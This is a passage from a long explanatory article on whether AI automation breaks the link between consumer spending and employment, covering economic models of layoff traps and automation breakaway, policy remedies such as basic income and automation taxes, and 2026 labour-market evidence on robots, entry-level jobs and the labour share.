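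Current employment of teachers is weak evidence of what parents want, because until recently no machine could do the job. Parents might insist on an adult for a five-year-old but accept software for a teenager learning calculus. Teaching could also employ many more people without any new product. A school that cut its classes from 25 pupils to five would need five times as many teachers, and rich parents already pay for something close to that.

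Spectators clearly want athletes to be human. Computers have long played better chess than any person, and people still spend more to watch humans play than to watch computers. But one match can entertain millions of viewers, so additional spending mostly raises the pay of a few stars. Trammell warns that a handful of top entertainers could keep labour's share of income above zero while typical workers' share became tiny.

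The law, rather than customer preference, decides who may hear a case. Trammell told Patel that he thinks such rules are transitional, because societies that let AI run their courts and legislatures might be more efficient and outcompete the rest. But voters may care about more than efficiency when deciding who can send them to prison. Even if they keep human judges forever, the number of judges depends on public budgets and the number of disputes, so extra consumer spending would create few of these jobs.

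### How many people could this employ?

The nearly 50 million Americans in Imas's broad category are a little under a third of the country's roughly 160 million workers. That figure overstates the number of jobs in which customers insist on a person, because it includes a hospital's billing clerks as well as its nurses. But the sector could also grow beyond its current size, since displaced workers could move into it and offer services that few people can afford today, such as a personal trainer or a private cook.

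Switzerland's watch industry shows that when customers pay more for human work, the business can be very profitable without employing many people. In the 1970s, cheap quartz watches began to keep better time than the best mechanical ones, and the Swiss industry lost about two-thirds of its workforce. According to *The Human Premium*, the surviving companies then sold mechanical watches as the work of human hands and had the most profitable decades in their history.

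Customers' limited time restricts this kind of work less than one might expect. If all 160 million American workers spent 1,800 hours a year serving one customer at a time, each of the country's roughly 340 million people would receive about 2.3 hours of personal service a day. Small children and frail elderly people already need more than that, while a busy adult might find that much tiresome. Cooking and furniture making take up little of the customer's time, so customers could buy far more hours of such work than they would want to spend with a therapist. Customers probably have enough time for human services to employ most people, but they would also need the income to pay for these services and would have to prefer them to everything else machines could offer.

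## Where the buyers' income would come from

Most people get the money they spend from work, so if machines took over that work, many customers would have less to spend. In a shortage of spending, firms could produce more but customers aren't buying. That is different from a broken link between demand and employment, where customers are buying but machines do the extra work. The common argument that automation must stop itself, because nobody could buy what the machines made, confuses the two.

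### A test for a broken link

Suppose a government sends households money and they spend it all. If firms respond by hiring people or raising pay, a shortage of spending was holding back jobs or pay, but if only output rises, the link between demand and employment is broken.

The test works only if there is spare capacity or time to build more. When neither people nor machines are idle, extra money mostly raises prices at first. An economy can also have both failures at once, when spending is too low and each extra million spent supports far fewer jobs than it used to.

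The Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank that studies workers' pay, expects jobs to recover. It argues that growing industries can more than replace the jobs that technology removes "as long as we maintain aggregate demand", meaning total spending by households, businesses and governments. In the mid-2010s, employers used software that automatically rejected applicants who had been out of work for six months, and some people wanted to ban it. The institute blames long-term unemployment in those years on weak spending rather than the software, because there were too few jobs for everyone who wanted one. As overall unemployment fell later in the decade, long-term unemployment fell even faster. In the late 1990s, the internet brought a sharp rise in productivity, yet unemployment was low and pay grew well.

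Both episodes pass the test, but in each, firms had to hire people to expand. Maintaining demand is enough to keep people employed only if the growing industries still need workers. The institute admits that AI could be the exception, though it sees no evidence of this so far. It thinks employers' bargaining power has harmed American workers far more than technology has.

### How automation could cause a slump

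Automation can reduce spending even while the link between demand and employment holds. In *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, Fornaro and Wolf (2026) model an economy where workers spend everything they earn, while the owners of capital, roughly the richest tenth, save a larger share of their income as they get richer. Automation moves income from workers to owners, so consumption falls. Weak sales then discourage firms from investing.

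In one numerical example, capital's share of income rises from 40% to 43%, and the economy can produce 10% more. But if the central bank keeps the inflation-adjusted interest rate unchanged, output falls by about 7%. Workers' income falls by about 12%, because they get a smaller share of a smaller total.

If the central bank instead sets interest rates to keep everyone employed, the same technology causes a boom, and workers eventually consume more than they did before. Extra spending restores jobs in this model because people still do a large share of the tasks. But the central bank may not be able to maintain full employment alone. Firms want fewer workers at first, so full employment requires lower real wages. Employers rarely cut pay in money terms, so prices have to rise instead. Later, spending may be so weak that interest rates would have to go below zero. Fornaro and Wolf therefore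 recommend employment subsidies or lower taxes on labour, which make hiring cheaper and support workers' spending. They don't claim that such a slump is the most likely outcome.

### The AI layoff trap

Firms might foresee the loss of customers and still go ahead. Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, explain why. A firm that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving, but the worker's lost spending is spread over every firm in the industry. In the simplest version of their model, a firm automates a task if

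wage − cost of AI > lost sales ÷ number of firms

where

lost sales = wage × share of income spent in the industry × share of lost pay not recovered

Displaced workers can recover some of their lost pay through new jobs or benefits. Suppose a worker earns $100 for a task that AI can do for $80. Suppose also that displaced workers recover a quarter of their lost pay, and that workers spend 80% of their income in the industry, which stands in for most of the economy. Each automated task then saves $20, but it lowers workers' income by $75 and the industry's sales by $60.

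| Firms in the industry | Firm's own lost sales per task | Gain from automating alone | Gain per firm if all automate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60.00 | −$40.00 | −$40 |
| 2 | $30.00 | −$10.00 | −$40 |
| 5 | $12.00 | $8.00 | −$40 |
| 10 | $6.00 | $14.00 | −$40 |
| 100 | $0.60 | $19.40 | −$40 |

A monopolist would keep its workers because it would bear the whole loss of demand from laying them off. With more than three firms, each gains by automating, whatever the others do, and all end up worse off. More competition makes the problem worse because each firm bears less of the loss. A voluntary agreement wouldn't solve it, because any firm that broke the agreement would earn more.

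More productive AI can increase the excess automation too. If AI produces more per task than a person, a firm can use it to take customers from its rivals, but once every firm does this, none has gained market share. Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that prices would fall, so customers would get more for each dollar. The harm to the whole economy is therefore smaller than the firms' losses in dollars.

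The trap also depends on AI being only moderately cheap. If AI cost $20 per task instead of $80, automating each task would save $80 and lose $60 of sales, so the firms would profit from automating together. Workers would still lose their jobs, but owners would no longer have a shared profit motive to hold back.

### Which remedies work in the trap

A basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, doesn't change what firms do in this model. It adds the same amount to a firm's sales whether or not the firm automates, so with ten firms the gain from automating is still $14 a task. A tax on profits doesn't change what firms do either, for a similar reason. If the government takes 30% of profit either way, the choice that earns more before the tax still earns more after it.

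Giving workers a share of profits helps somewhat, because it returns some of the savings to people who spend them. With ten firms, giving workers half of all profits has the same effect as raising each firm's own loss from $6 to about $9.40 a task, which is still well below the $20 saving. Stopping automation in this example would require giving workers about 97% of profits. Firms wouldn't share profits voluntarily, because a firm that gave its workers an extra dollar would get back only eight cents in sales.

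Falling wages reduce the incentive to automate, but they also reduce workers' spending. Retraining addresses the cause more directly, since a displaced worker who finds an equally good job spends as much as before. The trap would disappear if every displaced worker found such a job.

Falk and Tsoukalas favour a tax on each automated task, equal to the sales that other firms lose. With ten firms, the tax is $54. A firm that automates would also lose $6 of its own sales, so it would bear the full $60 and therefore keeps the worker. The government could spend any revenue on retraining, and the tax could fall as displaced workers recovered more of their pay. But the tax wouldn't preserve every job, since firms would still automate if AI cost $20.

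The result for basic income needs care because each firm in the basic model has a fixed number of tasks, so extra spending raises prices and profits without creating any work. In a real slump, firms with more orders can take on more tasks and hire people to do them. The model explains well why firms might automate too much, but it can't show whether the link between demand and employment is broken, because it rules out extra work.

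It also covers only one period and takes as given how much of their pay displaced workers recover. Falk and Tsoukalas defend a low figure by citing studies of past layoffs, in which workers suffered large and lasting losses. They accept that recovery improves with time as people retrain and new occupations appear. In *Too Fast to Adjust*, Levy Yeyati (2026) gives a reason time might not be enough. Retraining programmes have limited places, so if firms adopt AI quickly, some displaced workers become discouraged and leave the labour force for good. Two economies that reach the same level of automation at different speeds could therefore end up with different numbers of people in work.

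If workers leave the workforce, employment could stay low after spending recovers, which could look like a broken link between demand and employment. Pay can help distinguish the two cases. It will rise if firms still need people and have to compete for the workers who remain, but not if machines meet the extra orders.

### Does the lost income come back?

The usual reply to fears of collapsing demand is that the income workers lose goes to somebody else. Gerard MacDonell, the founder of Front Harbor Macro Research, made this argument in response to a widely read Citrini Research scenario in which AI layoffs reduce sales and falling sales lead to more layoffs. According to the financial site Finviz, he cited Say's law, the principle that producing something generates an equal amount of income, and argued that whoever receives the income is likely to spend it.

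Falk and Tsoukalas tried a version of their model in which owners spend their profits. In the example, owners gain $20 from automating a task but the industry loses $60 of sales, so they would have to spend three times their gain to replace those sales. But the worker used to receive $100, and the other $80 now goes to the AI supplier. In the model, none of that $80 comes back to the industry. In reality, it goes to AI companies' staff and shareholders, chipmakers and power companies, who also buy things. The reply is therefore a stronger argument against a general collapse in spending than the model suggests.

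But a single city or region may actually lose the $80. *The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) studies local firms, such as law practices and design studios, that choose between keeping a team of specialists and paying an outside company for AI. A team costs the same regardless of sales, but clients pay more for its work. Suppose a firm with a team keeps 80 cents of each dollar of sales after AI fees, and a firm without one keeps 60 cents. If the team costs $100,000, it is worth keeping only when sales exceed $500,000.

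Suppose each firm has $600,000 in sales if every firm keeps its team, because the teams spend their pay locally, and $400,000 if no firm keeps its team.

| What other firms do | Profit with a team | Profit without a team |
|---|---|---|
| Keep their teams | $380,000 | $360,000 |
| Automate | $220,000 | $240,000 |

Each firm does best by copying the others, so the region can get stuck with every firm automated or with every firm keeping its team. Firms earn far more if they all keep their teams, but none can profitably rebuild a team alone. Local ownership doesn't remove the problem, because automated firms still send more of each dollar to the outside supplier. Payments from automated firms to those with teams could get the region out of the automated position, and they could end once the teams were back. Falk and Tsoukalas's tax, by contrast, has to continue as long as displaced workers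 don't recover their income.

More spending can still create jobs in Banerjee and Wang's region. If outside customers raised each firm's sales from $400,000 to more than $500,000, firms would rebuild their teams. This assumes that people improve the service enough for a firm to keep more of each dollar. If AI alone did equally good work for the same fees, a firm would keep 80 cents of each dollar with or without a team, and the team would not be worth $100,000 at any level of sales.

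MacDonell's reply is weakest when owners save their new income and those savings don't pay for investment. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, this happens if interest rates are too high, and it can be hard to avoid once rates reach zero. If owners invest, their spending supports output, but new machines create jobs only if people help to make them. So even if Say's law is right that there will be buyers for what is produced, producing it may not employ anyone.

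### When machines pay for more machines

Workers save as well as spend. Edhan and Hellman (2026) point out in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* that Jeffrey Sachs and Laurence Kotlikoff showed in 2012 how displaced workers' lower income can reduce their saving and therefore later investment. Suppose workers earn 60 and save 20%, while owners earn 40 and save 10%. Total saving is 16. If automation moves 20 of income from workers to owners without raising output, saving falls to 14, leaving less to invest in new machines.

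Fornaro and Wolf get a slump by assuming the opposite, that owners save more than workers do. If the two saving rates in the example were reversed, the same shift in income would raise saving from 14 to 16. Automation can't cause both problems at once, and which one it causes depends on who saves more. Fornaro and Wolf cite evidence that the richest Americans save more as their income rises, which suggests that weak spending is the more likely problem in the United States.

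Edhan and Hellman ask when automation would stop needing workers' savings at all. They call this point automation breakaway, and it comes when

savings from machine income ≥ investment needed to continue automating

Machine income includes the return on ordinary capital and the income from "artificial labour", meaning AI and robots that do people's work but which owners can buy and accumulate like capital. The necessary investment covers maintaining existing machines and AI as well as automating more tasks.

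For example, suppose output is 100, of which 40 goes to ordinary capital and 60 to people and artificial labour together. Owners of the capital and artificial labour save 30% of their income, and continued automation needs investment of 20. If artificial labour earns a quarter of the 60, owners receive 55 and save 16.5, so workers' savings have to cover the remaining 3.5. If it earns half, owners receive 70 and save 21, which is enough. People still earn 30% of all income in that case, so breakaway can come long before complete automation.

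Breakaway can advance even while output falls. Suppose more automation reduces output from 100 to 95 but raises artificial labour's part to two-thirds. Machine income rises to 76 and owners' savings to 22.8, while workers' income drops from 30 to 19. The extra savings must also cover the rising cost of automating further, or the economy could come to depend on workers' money again. In Edhan and Hellman's benchmark, automating at a constant pace costs five times as much when 90% of tasks are automated as when 50% are.

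Workers' total income could rise or fall after breakaway. More artificial labour raises it if machines are poor substitutes for workers and lowers it if they are close substitutes. A job also survives as long as it has at least one core task that machines can't do. If machines can do 90% of tasks, and core tasks are spread independently across jobs, about 65% of jobs with ten core tasks still need a person. That share falls below 10% if machines can do 99% of tasks.

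This theory weakens the claim that automation must stop itself. Before breakaway, falling wages could cut off funding for automation, but afterwards owners could keep paying for it out of their own income. But the model assumes that the economy always sells everything it can produce, so it doesn't rule out a slump. It also takes the pace of further automation as given, and doesn't explain why owners would want ever more machines if other people couldn't afford the products. One possible reason is the closed loop that Patel described, in which machine-run firms sell to one another.

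### What the main proposals would restore

Governments could replace the income that workers lose in several ways, but few of these would also replace the jobs.

| Proposal | Effect on buyers' income | Effect on jobs in a slump | Effect on jobs if the link is broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income | Replaces lost pay | Creates jobs as people spend | None |
| Shared ownership | Replaces lost pay with dividends | Creates jobs as people spend | None |
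| Public employment | Replaces lost pay with public wages | Creates jobs | Creates the jobs that the government pays for |
| Shorter hours | Shares out pay | Shares out work | Shares out any work that remains |
| Automation tax | Protects some pay | Protects some jobs | Can restore the link if it makes machines cost more than people |

A basic income could be generous in an economy full of machines. In the earlier example based on Restrepo's theory, compute earned 12,000 in total, while 200 people earned 1,200 between them. A 10% tax on machine income, shared equally, would double the average person's income. Machines would still fill any extra orders, except where customers wanted a person to do the work. Falk and Tsoukalas support basic income to protect living standards while a separate tax reduces automation. They also warn that it could attract more firms into an industry, worsening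 the layoff trap, though they limit these conclusions to the simple payment in their model. Paying only displaced workers would do more to reduce the trap, but might weaken their incentive to find a new job.

Shared ownership has a similar effect, with the advantage that dividends can keep growing with the economy even if wages have reached the ceiling set by the cost of machines. However, people could lose this income by selling their shares, and a worker who owned shares only in their employer could lose both job and dividends if it failed. A public fund that held shares in many companies for everyone would avoid both risks.

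Public employment creates jobs even when private spending doesn't, because the government hires people directly. This is close to Mill's distinction between buying products and paying for labour. Public employment could also create a new link between spending and jobs. If the government took 20% of an extra $1 million in sales and spent it on staff at $60,000 each, it could hire three more people, even if machines had made everything that customers bought. One objection is that the government would often be paying people for work that machines could do more cheaply, so it could just give them the money without the job. The objection is weaker for services such as care and teaching, where many people may prefer to deal with a person, and for workers who value having a job for its own sake.

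Shorter hours could spread the remaining work over more people. In a blog post, *Big insight for the AI will take all the jobs gang* (Baker, 2026), the economist Dean Baker points out that working hours aren't fixed. If an economy needs 3,000 hours of human work a week, it can employ 75 people for 40 hours or 100 people for 30. Keynes had the same idea when he suggested a fifteen-hour week.

Sharing work by shortening the week can prevent unemployment, but it doesn't replace the lost income. At $30 an hour, cutting the week from 40 hours to 30 lowers weekly pay from $1,200 to $900. Employers would have to pay $40 an hour to make up the difference, and if a machine could do the work for $35 an hour, they would buy the machine. So once the cost of machines limits pay, workers need another source of income to afford shorter hours. And if customers spend more but machines do the extra work, people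 still have only 3,000 hours of work to share.

### Who would pay

All the proposals that replace income need money from people who gain from automation. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) examines how a government could compensate workers whom AI replaces when a monopoly supplies the AI. Early on, the monopoly's profits are too small to cover workers' losses, even if the government takes all of them, so the government also has to tax workers whose pay AI has raised. A profit tax alone is enough only once AI becomes much more productive, and many people could lose their jobs before then. Under complete automation, the government could also lose the revenue from taxing workers whom AI used to help, since machines would compete with them.

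Existing taxes can encourage employers to automate. Employers pay payroll tax on staff but not on AI, as *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out. With a 10% payroll tax, a worker paid $60,000 costs $66,000, so an employer saves money by switching to AI that costs $63,000, even though the worker would be cheaper without the tax. Extending payroll tax to AI is hard because AI has no salary to measure. A tax on companies' use of AI would be easier, but if it covered only AI bought from outside suppliers, large companies could avoid it by building their own. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* suggests adding a tax on data centres to close that gap.

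Critics object that companies would respond to such taxes by using less AI or moving it abroad. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) tests both objections in a model and finds that the risk of AI moving abroad depends on what the government taxes. If the United States taxed American suppliers for each unit of text their AI processed, customers could switch to foreign suppliers. Taxing the value of AI services in the country where people use them would carry less of this risk, because the tax would apply wherever the computers were.

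## What labour-market evidence shows so far

How urgently governments need such taxes depends partly on how much human work machines have already replaced. Industrial robots provide the longest record, because factories have used them in large numbers since the 1990s, long enough for economists to see what happened to the workers.

### Robots in American towns

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, studied 722 local labour markets between 1990 and 2007, when American employers added about one robot per thousand workers. Nobody had counted the robots in each area, so they estimated an area's exposure from its industries. For example, if carmakers add 20 robots per thousand workers and food factories add one, an area with 30% of its workers in car plants and 10% in food factories has an exposure of 6.1 robots per thousand workers. With the proportions reversed, its exposure is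 2.3.

American factories may also buy robots because of conditions specific to the United States, such as a shortage of workers, which would distort the comparison. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore measured each industry's pace of adoption using data from European countries that were ahead of the United States in robotics.

"Robots and Jobs: Evidence from US Labor Markets" found that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77%, compared with a town with no exposure to robots. That comes to about six jobs lost per robot. Some of these were in construction and shops, where demand fell because factory workers had less to spend.

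These local figures leave out the benefits of robots to people elsewhere. Robots make cars cheaper, which leaves buyers across the country with more money for other things, and the shareholders who profit from robots may live anywhere. If those benefits raised employment equally in every town, a comparison between towns could not detect them. Acemoglu and Restrepo used a model of trade between towns to account for them, which roughly halved the estimated loss. They estimated that, across the country, one more robot per thousand workers lowered wages by 0.42% and the employment rate by 0.2 percentage points, or about 3.3 jobs per robot. Brown's *A new study measures the actual impact of robots on jobs* puts the total at about 400,000 jobs lost. The national estimate is less certain than the local one because it depends on the model as well as the data.

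The towns most exposed to robots were not already declining between 1970 and 1990, which makes it more likely that robots caused the losses. Other computer equipment and machinery did not have the same effect. This fits the theory that workers lose when machines take over their tasks, rather than whenever firms invest.

### Germany and other countries

Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues applied the same method to Germany between 1994 and 2014 in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021) and found no fall in total employment. Robots did reduce factory jobs, by two per robot according to *Adjusting to Robots* (2018), their earlier presentation of the research. But service firms, especially those that work for other businesses, created enough jobs to make up for the loss.

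As robots spread, most German factory workers stayed with their employers, often in new and better-paid roles, while those who had to leave usually lost income. Young people were affected most, because factories hired fewer of them and they started their careers in services instead. More workers were displaced where unions were weak, which may help explain why the American results are worse.

According to the 2018 presentation, wages and the labour share fell while productivity rose, even though total employment did not decline. Steady employment therefore doesn't prove that workers are sharing in growth.

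Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels compared industries in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007. In *Robots at Work* (2018), they estimate that robots added about 0.36 percentage points to annual productivity growth and find no significant fall in total employment, though less skilled workers' share of employment declined. Their earlier article, *How much do robots affect jobs and productivity?* (2015), also reported higher wages and no significant effect on the labour share.

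Results depend heavily on what researchers compare. Brown describes a French study in which manufacturers that bought robots became more productive and profitable, while employment across their industry fell. A firm with robots can take customers from its rivals, so a study limited to such firms would miss the jobs their rivals cut.

According to Brown, Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates implied that quadrupling the world's robots between 2015 and 2025 would lower the American employment rate by about one percentage point, and that slightly less than tripling them would lower it by 0.6 points. The number of robots in use rose from about 1.5 million to 5 million, a little over threefold, though China installed a large share of them. Yet in 2026, employment among Americans of prime working age was close to its record. It might have been even higher without robots, but other forces clearly mattered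 more.

### AI and entry-level jobs

The best-known evidence on AI comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month until June 2026. It ranks occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could affect. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier, the gap was 15%.

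Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. Base pay hardly changed, and employers mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing staff, much as German factories had done when they bought robots.

Some of the 19% gap could come from young people moving from exposed to unexposed occupations, so it doesn't measure the share of these jobs that disappeared from the economy. If each group employed 100 young people and ten moved, employment would be 90 in the exposed group and 110 in the other, a gap of 18% with nobody out of work. Such moves can't explain the whole gap, because total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by about 2% while employment grew in every older age group.

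It is harder to establish whether AI caused the gap. Fortune (2026) reports that Google economists blamed interest rates, while others pointed to overhiring by technology companies, remote work and the after-effects of the pandemic. Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo said employers were hiring few people of any kind and laying off few.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the gap remains when they leave out technology firms and allow for interest rates and remote work, and that it kept widening long after interest rates peaked. They also used records of what people ask Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to do. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly had Claude do tasks for them, but not where they mostly used it to help with their own work, and interest rates don't explain that difference.

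Still, adjusting for education shrinks the gap. Something else may be hurting jobs for graduates, or AI may be best at the kind of written knowledge that colleges teach. In *No Widespread Displacement*, their summary of the paper, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) add that the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys, and that estimates adjusting for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the method. They describe their results as an early indicator, not proof that AI caused the decline.

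Other researchers have found little effect. Fairlie and Wu's *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (2026) used the government's household survey to examine June, July and August 2026. Recent graduates' unemployment did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one did not change the result. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that an October analysis by the Yale Budget Lab also found no clear link between AI use and employment.

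These findings don't necessarily conflict. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer may take a job that AI affects less, so employment falls in one occupation without raising unemployment. In the interview with Patel, Imas said that automating the work of American telephone operators took 20 years, from 1920 to 1940. Most of the operators found other jobs, but at lower pay and often with less work than they wanted, which would barely have shown up in the unemployment rate.

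### Jobs and hiring in late 2026

American unemployment fell from 4.1% in October 2026 to 4.0% in November. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, explains that it fell because people left the labour force, which shrank by about 178,000 in the month and by 1 million over the year. According to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026), economists had expected employers to add 90,000 jobs that month, and the government lowered its job counts for September and October by 78,000.

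Carl Weinberg, an economist Rainey quotes, called the report "awesomely strong". He argued that employers can't add many workers when nearly everyone who wants a job already has one. Competition for workers should then raise pay. But hourly wages grew by 3% over the year while prices rose by 3.7%, so an hour's pay bought less. A weak break could produce low unemployment and stagnant pay, but so could a burst of inflation that wages have not yet caught up with. One year's figures can't distinguish the two.

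A report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs (described in Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). About 31.9 million people had white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. The 1.5 million figure assumes that the old trend would have continued without AI. The report acknowledges that heavy hiring during the pandemic and the higher interest rates that followed may both have contributed to the shortfall.

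### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

Employers cite AI as a reason for both layoffs and reduced hiring, according to a June 2026 report from the employer-review website Glassdoor, described in *Labor share of economic growth hits new low* (Scheid, 2026). Spending on AI also creates jobs. It helped American manufacturers add 13,000 in November, Rainey reports, though such jobs may last only as long as the investment does.

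The reasons companies give for layoffs are weak evidence for or against AI replacing workers. A chief executive may credit AI to make the business look efficient, since blaming falling sales or past overhiring would worry investors. A company may also cut staff to pay for AI, or because it expects AI to do their work later. But a company that fears bad publicity may replace people with AI without saying so. Counting layoffs would also miss the jobs that companies never advertised, which is where Brynjolfsson and colleagues found most of the change. Better evidence would be whether a company kept up its output after the layoffs without rehiring or using contractors.

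### Does growth still reach workers' pay?

The number of jobs per unit of output might seem a more direct measure of the link, but it has been falling since the Industrial Revolution. If a workforce produces 3% more, each unit of output needs about 3% fewer jobs. When pay also rises by 3%, workers still benefit from the growth. The labour share takes pay into account as well. In *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, the economist Jared Bernstein gives a simple formula for how it changes:

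change in labour share = growth in pay − inflation − productivity growth

If pay grew by 3%, prices by 3.7% and productivity by 2%, the labour share would fall by about 2.7%, for example from 54% to 52.5%.

The official measure of the American labour share has reached a record low. Scheid reported in June that it had fallen from 55.3% to 54.1% in a year. It averaged 62.4% in the 1980s. Before 2000, Bernstein notes, the share usually rose when unemployment was low, because workers could demand more. He finds it unusual that the share is now falling while unemployment is low. Of the current evidence, this combination looks most like a weak break.

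Scheid writes that workers received about 54 cents of every additional dollar of output, but 54.1% is their share of all output. They received a smaller share of the increase. If output was worth 100 in the first year and grew by 6% in dollar terms, total pay rose from 55.3 to 57.3, so workers received about 2 of the additional 6, or 34%.

This figure comes closer to measuring the link between demand and employment, but it is very unreliable over a single year, because an error of half a percentage point in either year's labour share would change it by eight or nine points. It is steadier over a longer period. Since the mid-1990s, output in dollars has grown about fourfold and the labour share has fallen from about 62% to 54%, so workers received roughly half of the increase, whereas in a complete weak break they would receive none.

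### The dispute over the labour share

DiSalvo and York, in *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income*, argue that people misread the official measure, which had dropped to 53% by the second quarter of 2026. Much of the income that doesn't go to workers doesn't go to owners either. Their figures for a dollar of gross income in that quarter are approximately:

| Destination | Cents |
|---|---|
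| Employees' pay and benefits | 50.4 |
| Profits after tax, interest and rent | 17 |
| Owners of unincorporated businesses | 6.7 |
| Replacing worn-out buildings, equipment and software | 17 |
| Taxes on production, imports and company profits | 9.8 |

After replacement costs and taxes are subtracted, employees receive 68.3% of the remaining income, capital receives 22.6%, and people who run their own businesses receive 9.1%. The business owners' share combines pay for their work with a return on their investment. The employees' share is not at a record low, although it is below the levels of about 69% in the late 1940s and about 75% in the 1970s on the same measure.

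But labour's share has still fallen since the 1970s, and capital's share has risen from 17% to 22.6% since 2000. DiSalvo and York's measure suits the question of who is getting richer. The gross measure is more useful for finding out how much of customers' spending becomes pay, because the price of a product also has to cover worn-out machines and taxes.

Business owners' income also makes the labour share hard to measure. The official method assumes that owners earn the same hourly pay as employees and counts the rest of their income as a return on capital. DiSalvo and York estimate that the portion of owners' income counted this way has grown from less than a fifth in 1990 to about half. Tax changes have also encouraged owners to report pay as profit. Bernstein cites work by Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick that attributes about a third of the decline in the corporate labour share to this. Imas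 told Patel about another paper that found no decline under constant accounting rules.

AI may not have caused even the real part of the decline in labour's share. DiSalvo and York find that the largest jump in capital's share came in 2020 and 2021, before the current AI tools existed. According to Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, JPMorgan's Michael Feroli found a similar rise in companies' return on capital since the pandemic. Scheid reports that economists at the New York Fed found the labour share had fallen in ways that resembled earlier recessions. Others blame globalisation and the market power of very large companies. A company that faces little competition can keep more of each sale as profit even if it needs just as many workers.

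### Labour along the supply chain

The national labour share is an average over everything Americans produce, so a product that needs hardly any labour might not show up in it. But even in American electronics, where factories are highly automated, labour still earns about half the value once suppliers are included, according to the figure Trammell gave Patel.

Wages at the final factory can be a small part of a product's labour content, the share of its price that ends up as pay. Suppose a laptop sells for $1,000, and the assembler pays $50 in wages, keeps $150 and spends $800 on parts. If half of the $800 eventually becomes pay for people who design chips, mine metals and build machines, the laptop's labour content is 45%. Replacing every assembly worker with robots would reduce it only to 40%. For labour content to approach zero, machines would have to replace people at every stage.

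But these averages can overstate how many jobs an additional sale creates. The value of each laptop includes chip designers' pay, yet a company can sell twice as many laptops without designing the chip again. Higher sales may still lead it to develop more models, so some of the money could reach designers later. A stable labour content of 50% is good evidence that electronics still depend on people, but weaker evidence of how many people an extra order would employ.

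### Why this can't settle the question

All these figures come from economies in which machines can do only some of the work. In the example with one worker and ten machines, pay rose at first and later fell back to its starting level, and nobody could have predicted the fall from the early rise alone. Falling wages can mislead too, since in one of Korinek and Suh's scenarios wages collapse and then recover.

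Failed predictions are also a poor guide. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* notes that the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years. No such machines existed by 1985, so the failure of his prediction doesn't show what they would do to jobs.

Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists unnecessary failed because reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job and an ageing population needs more scans. American regulators have cleared more than 500 AI products for medical imaging, yet the country now has too few radiologists. This is strong evidence that automating a task can leave the job in place, but we can't infer much from it about a machine that could do all of a radiologist's tasks.

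Researchers can still test each premise of the argument separately. Robot trials can show whether machines are able to do physical work, and sales data can show whether customers will pay more for a person to do the work. No current data can show how an economy behaves when all the premises hold at once.

### What would count as evidence

A product that needed no paid work anywhere in its supply chain would be new, and Trammell thinks it would mark a real change. Spending more on it would create no jobs, except through what its owners did with the income. But one such product wouldn't show that the whole economy was heading the same way. If it became extremely cheap, consumers might spend very little on it and use the savings to pay people for other work, so Trammell considers the effect on the overall labour share ambiguous.

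Economists could also study what happens when outside customers suddenly order more from a town's firms, for example through a large defence contract. If each extra million dollars created fewer jobs each year and did not raise pay, even after firms had time to expand, the link would be weakening. Researchers would need to include suppliers in other towns to avoid the problem with local studies of robots. They would also need to compare similar products, because software contracts have always employed fewer people than contracts for uniforms.

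Pay in occupations with few available workers would also be informative. When plumbers are scarce and orders rise, their pay normally rises. If pay stopped rising in this way across many such occupations for several years, while machines handled the extra orders, the change would be hard to explain by a recession or a lack of training. It would also be significant if employers regularly gave newly invented kinds of work to machines from the start.

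A permanent break would look less likely if workers' pay still rose with sales in an industry where machines had been able to do every task at low cost for a decade. That would suggest that customers value human work in a way machines can't match. To measure this directly, Imas proposes asking customers how much more they would pay to keep a person in each part of a service, such as delivering a medical diagnosis.

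### How far forecasts disagree

Imas told Patel that Andrey Fradkin, Brian Jabarian and Andrew Koh had examined economists' forecasts for the labour market and found a great deal of disagreement "in every single direction". Some of the views already described also differ widely. Benzell thinks average real wages will probably be higher a century after the arrival of AGI than today, while Barnett thinks wages will probably fall below subsistence within 100 years. Both accept that machines may become able to do every job, so they disagree largely about how scarce land and equipment will become and how long better technology can make up for that scarcity.

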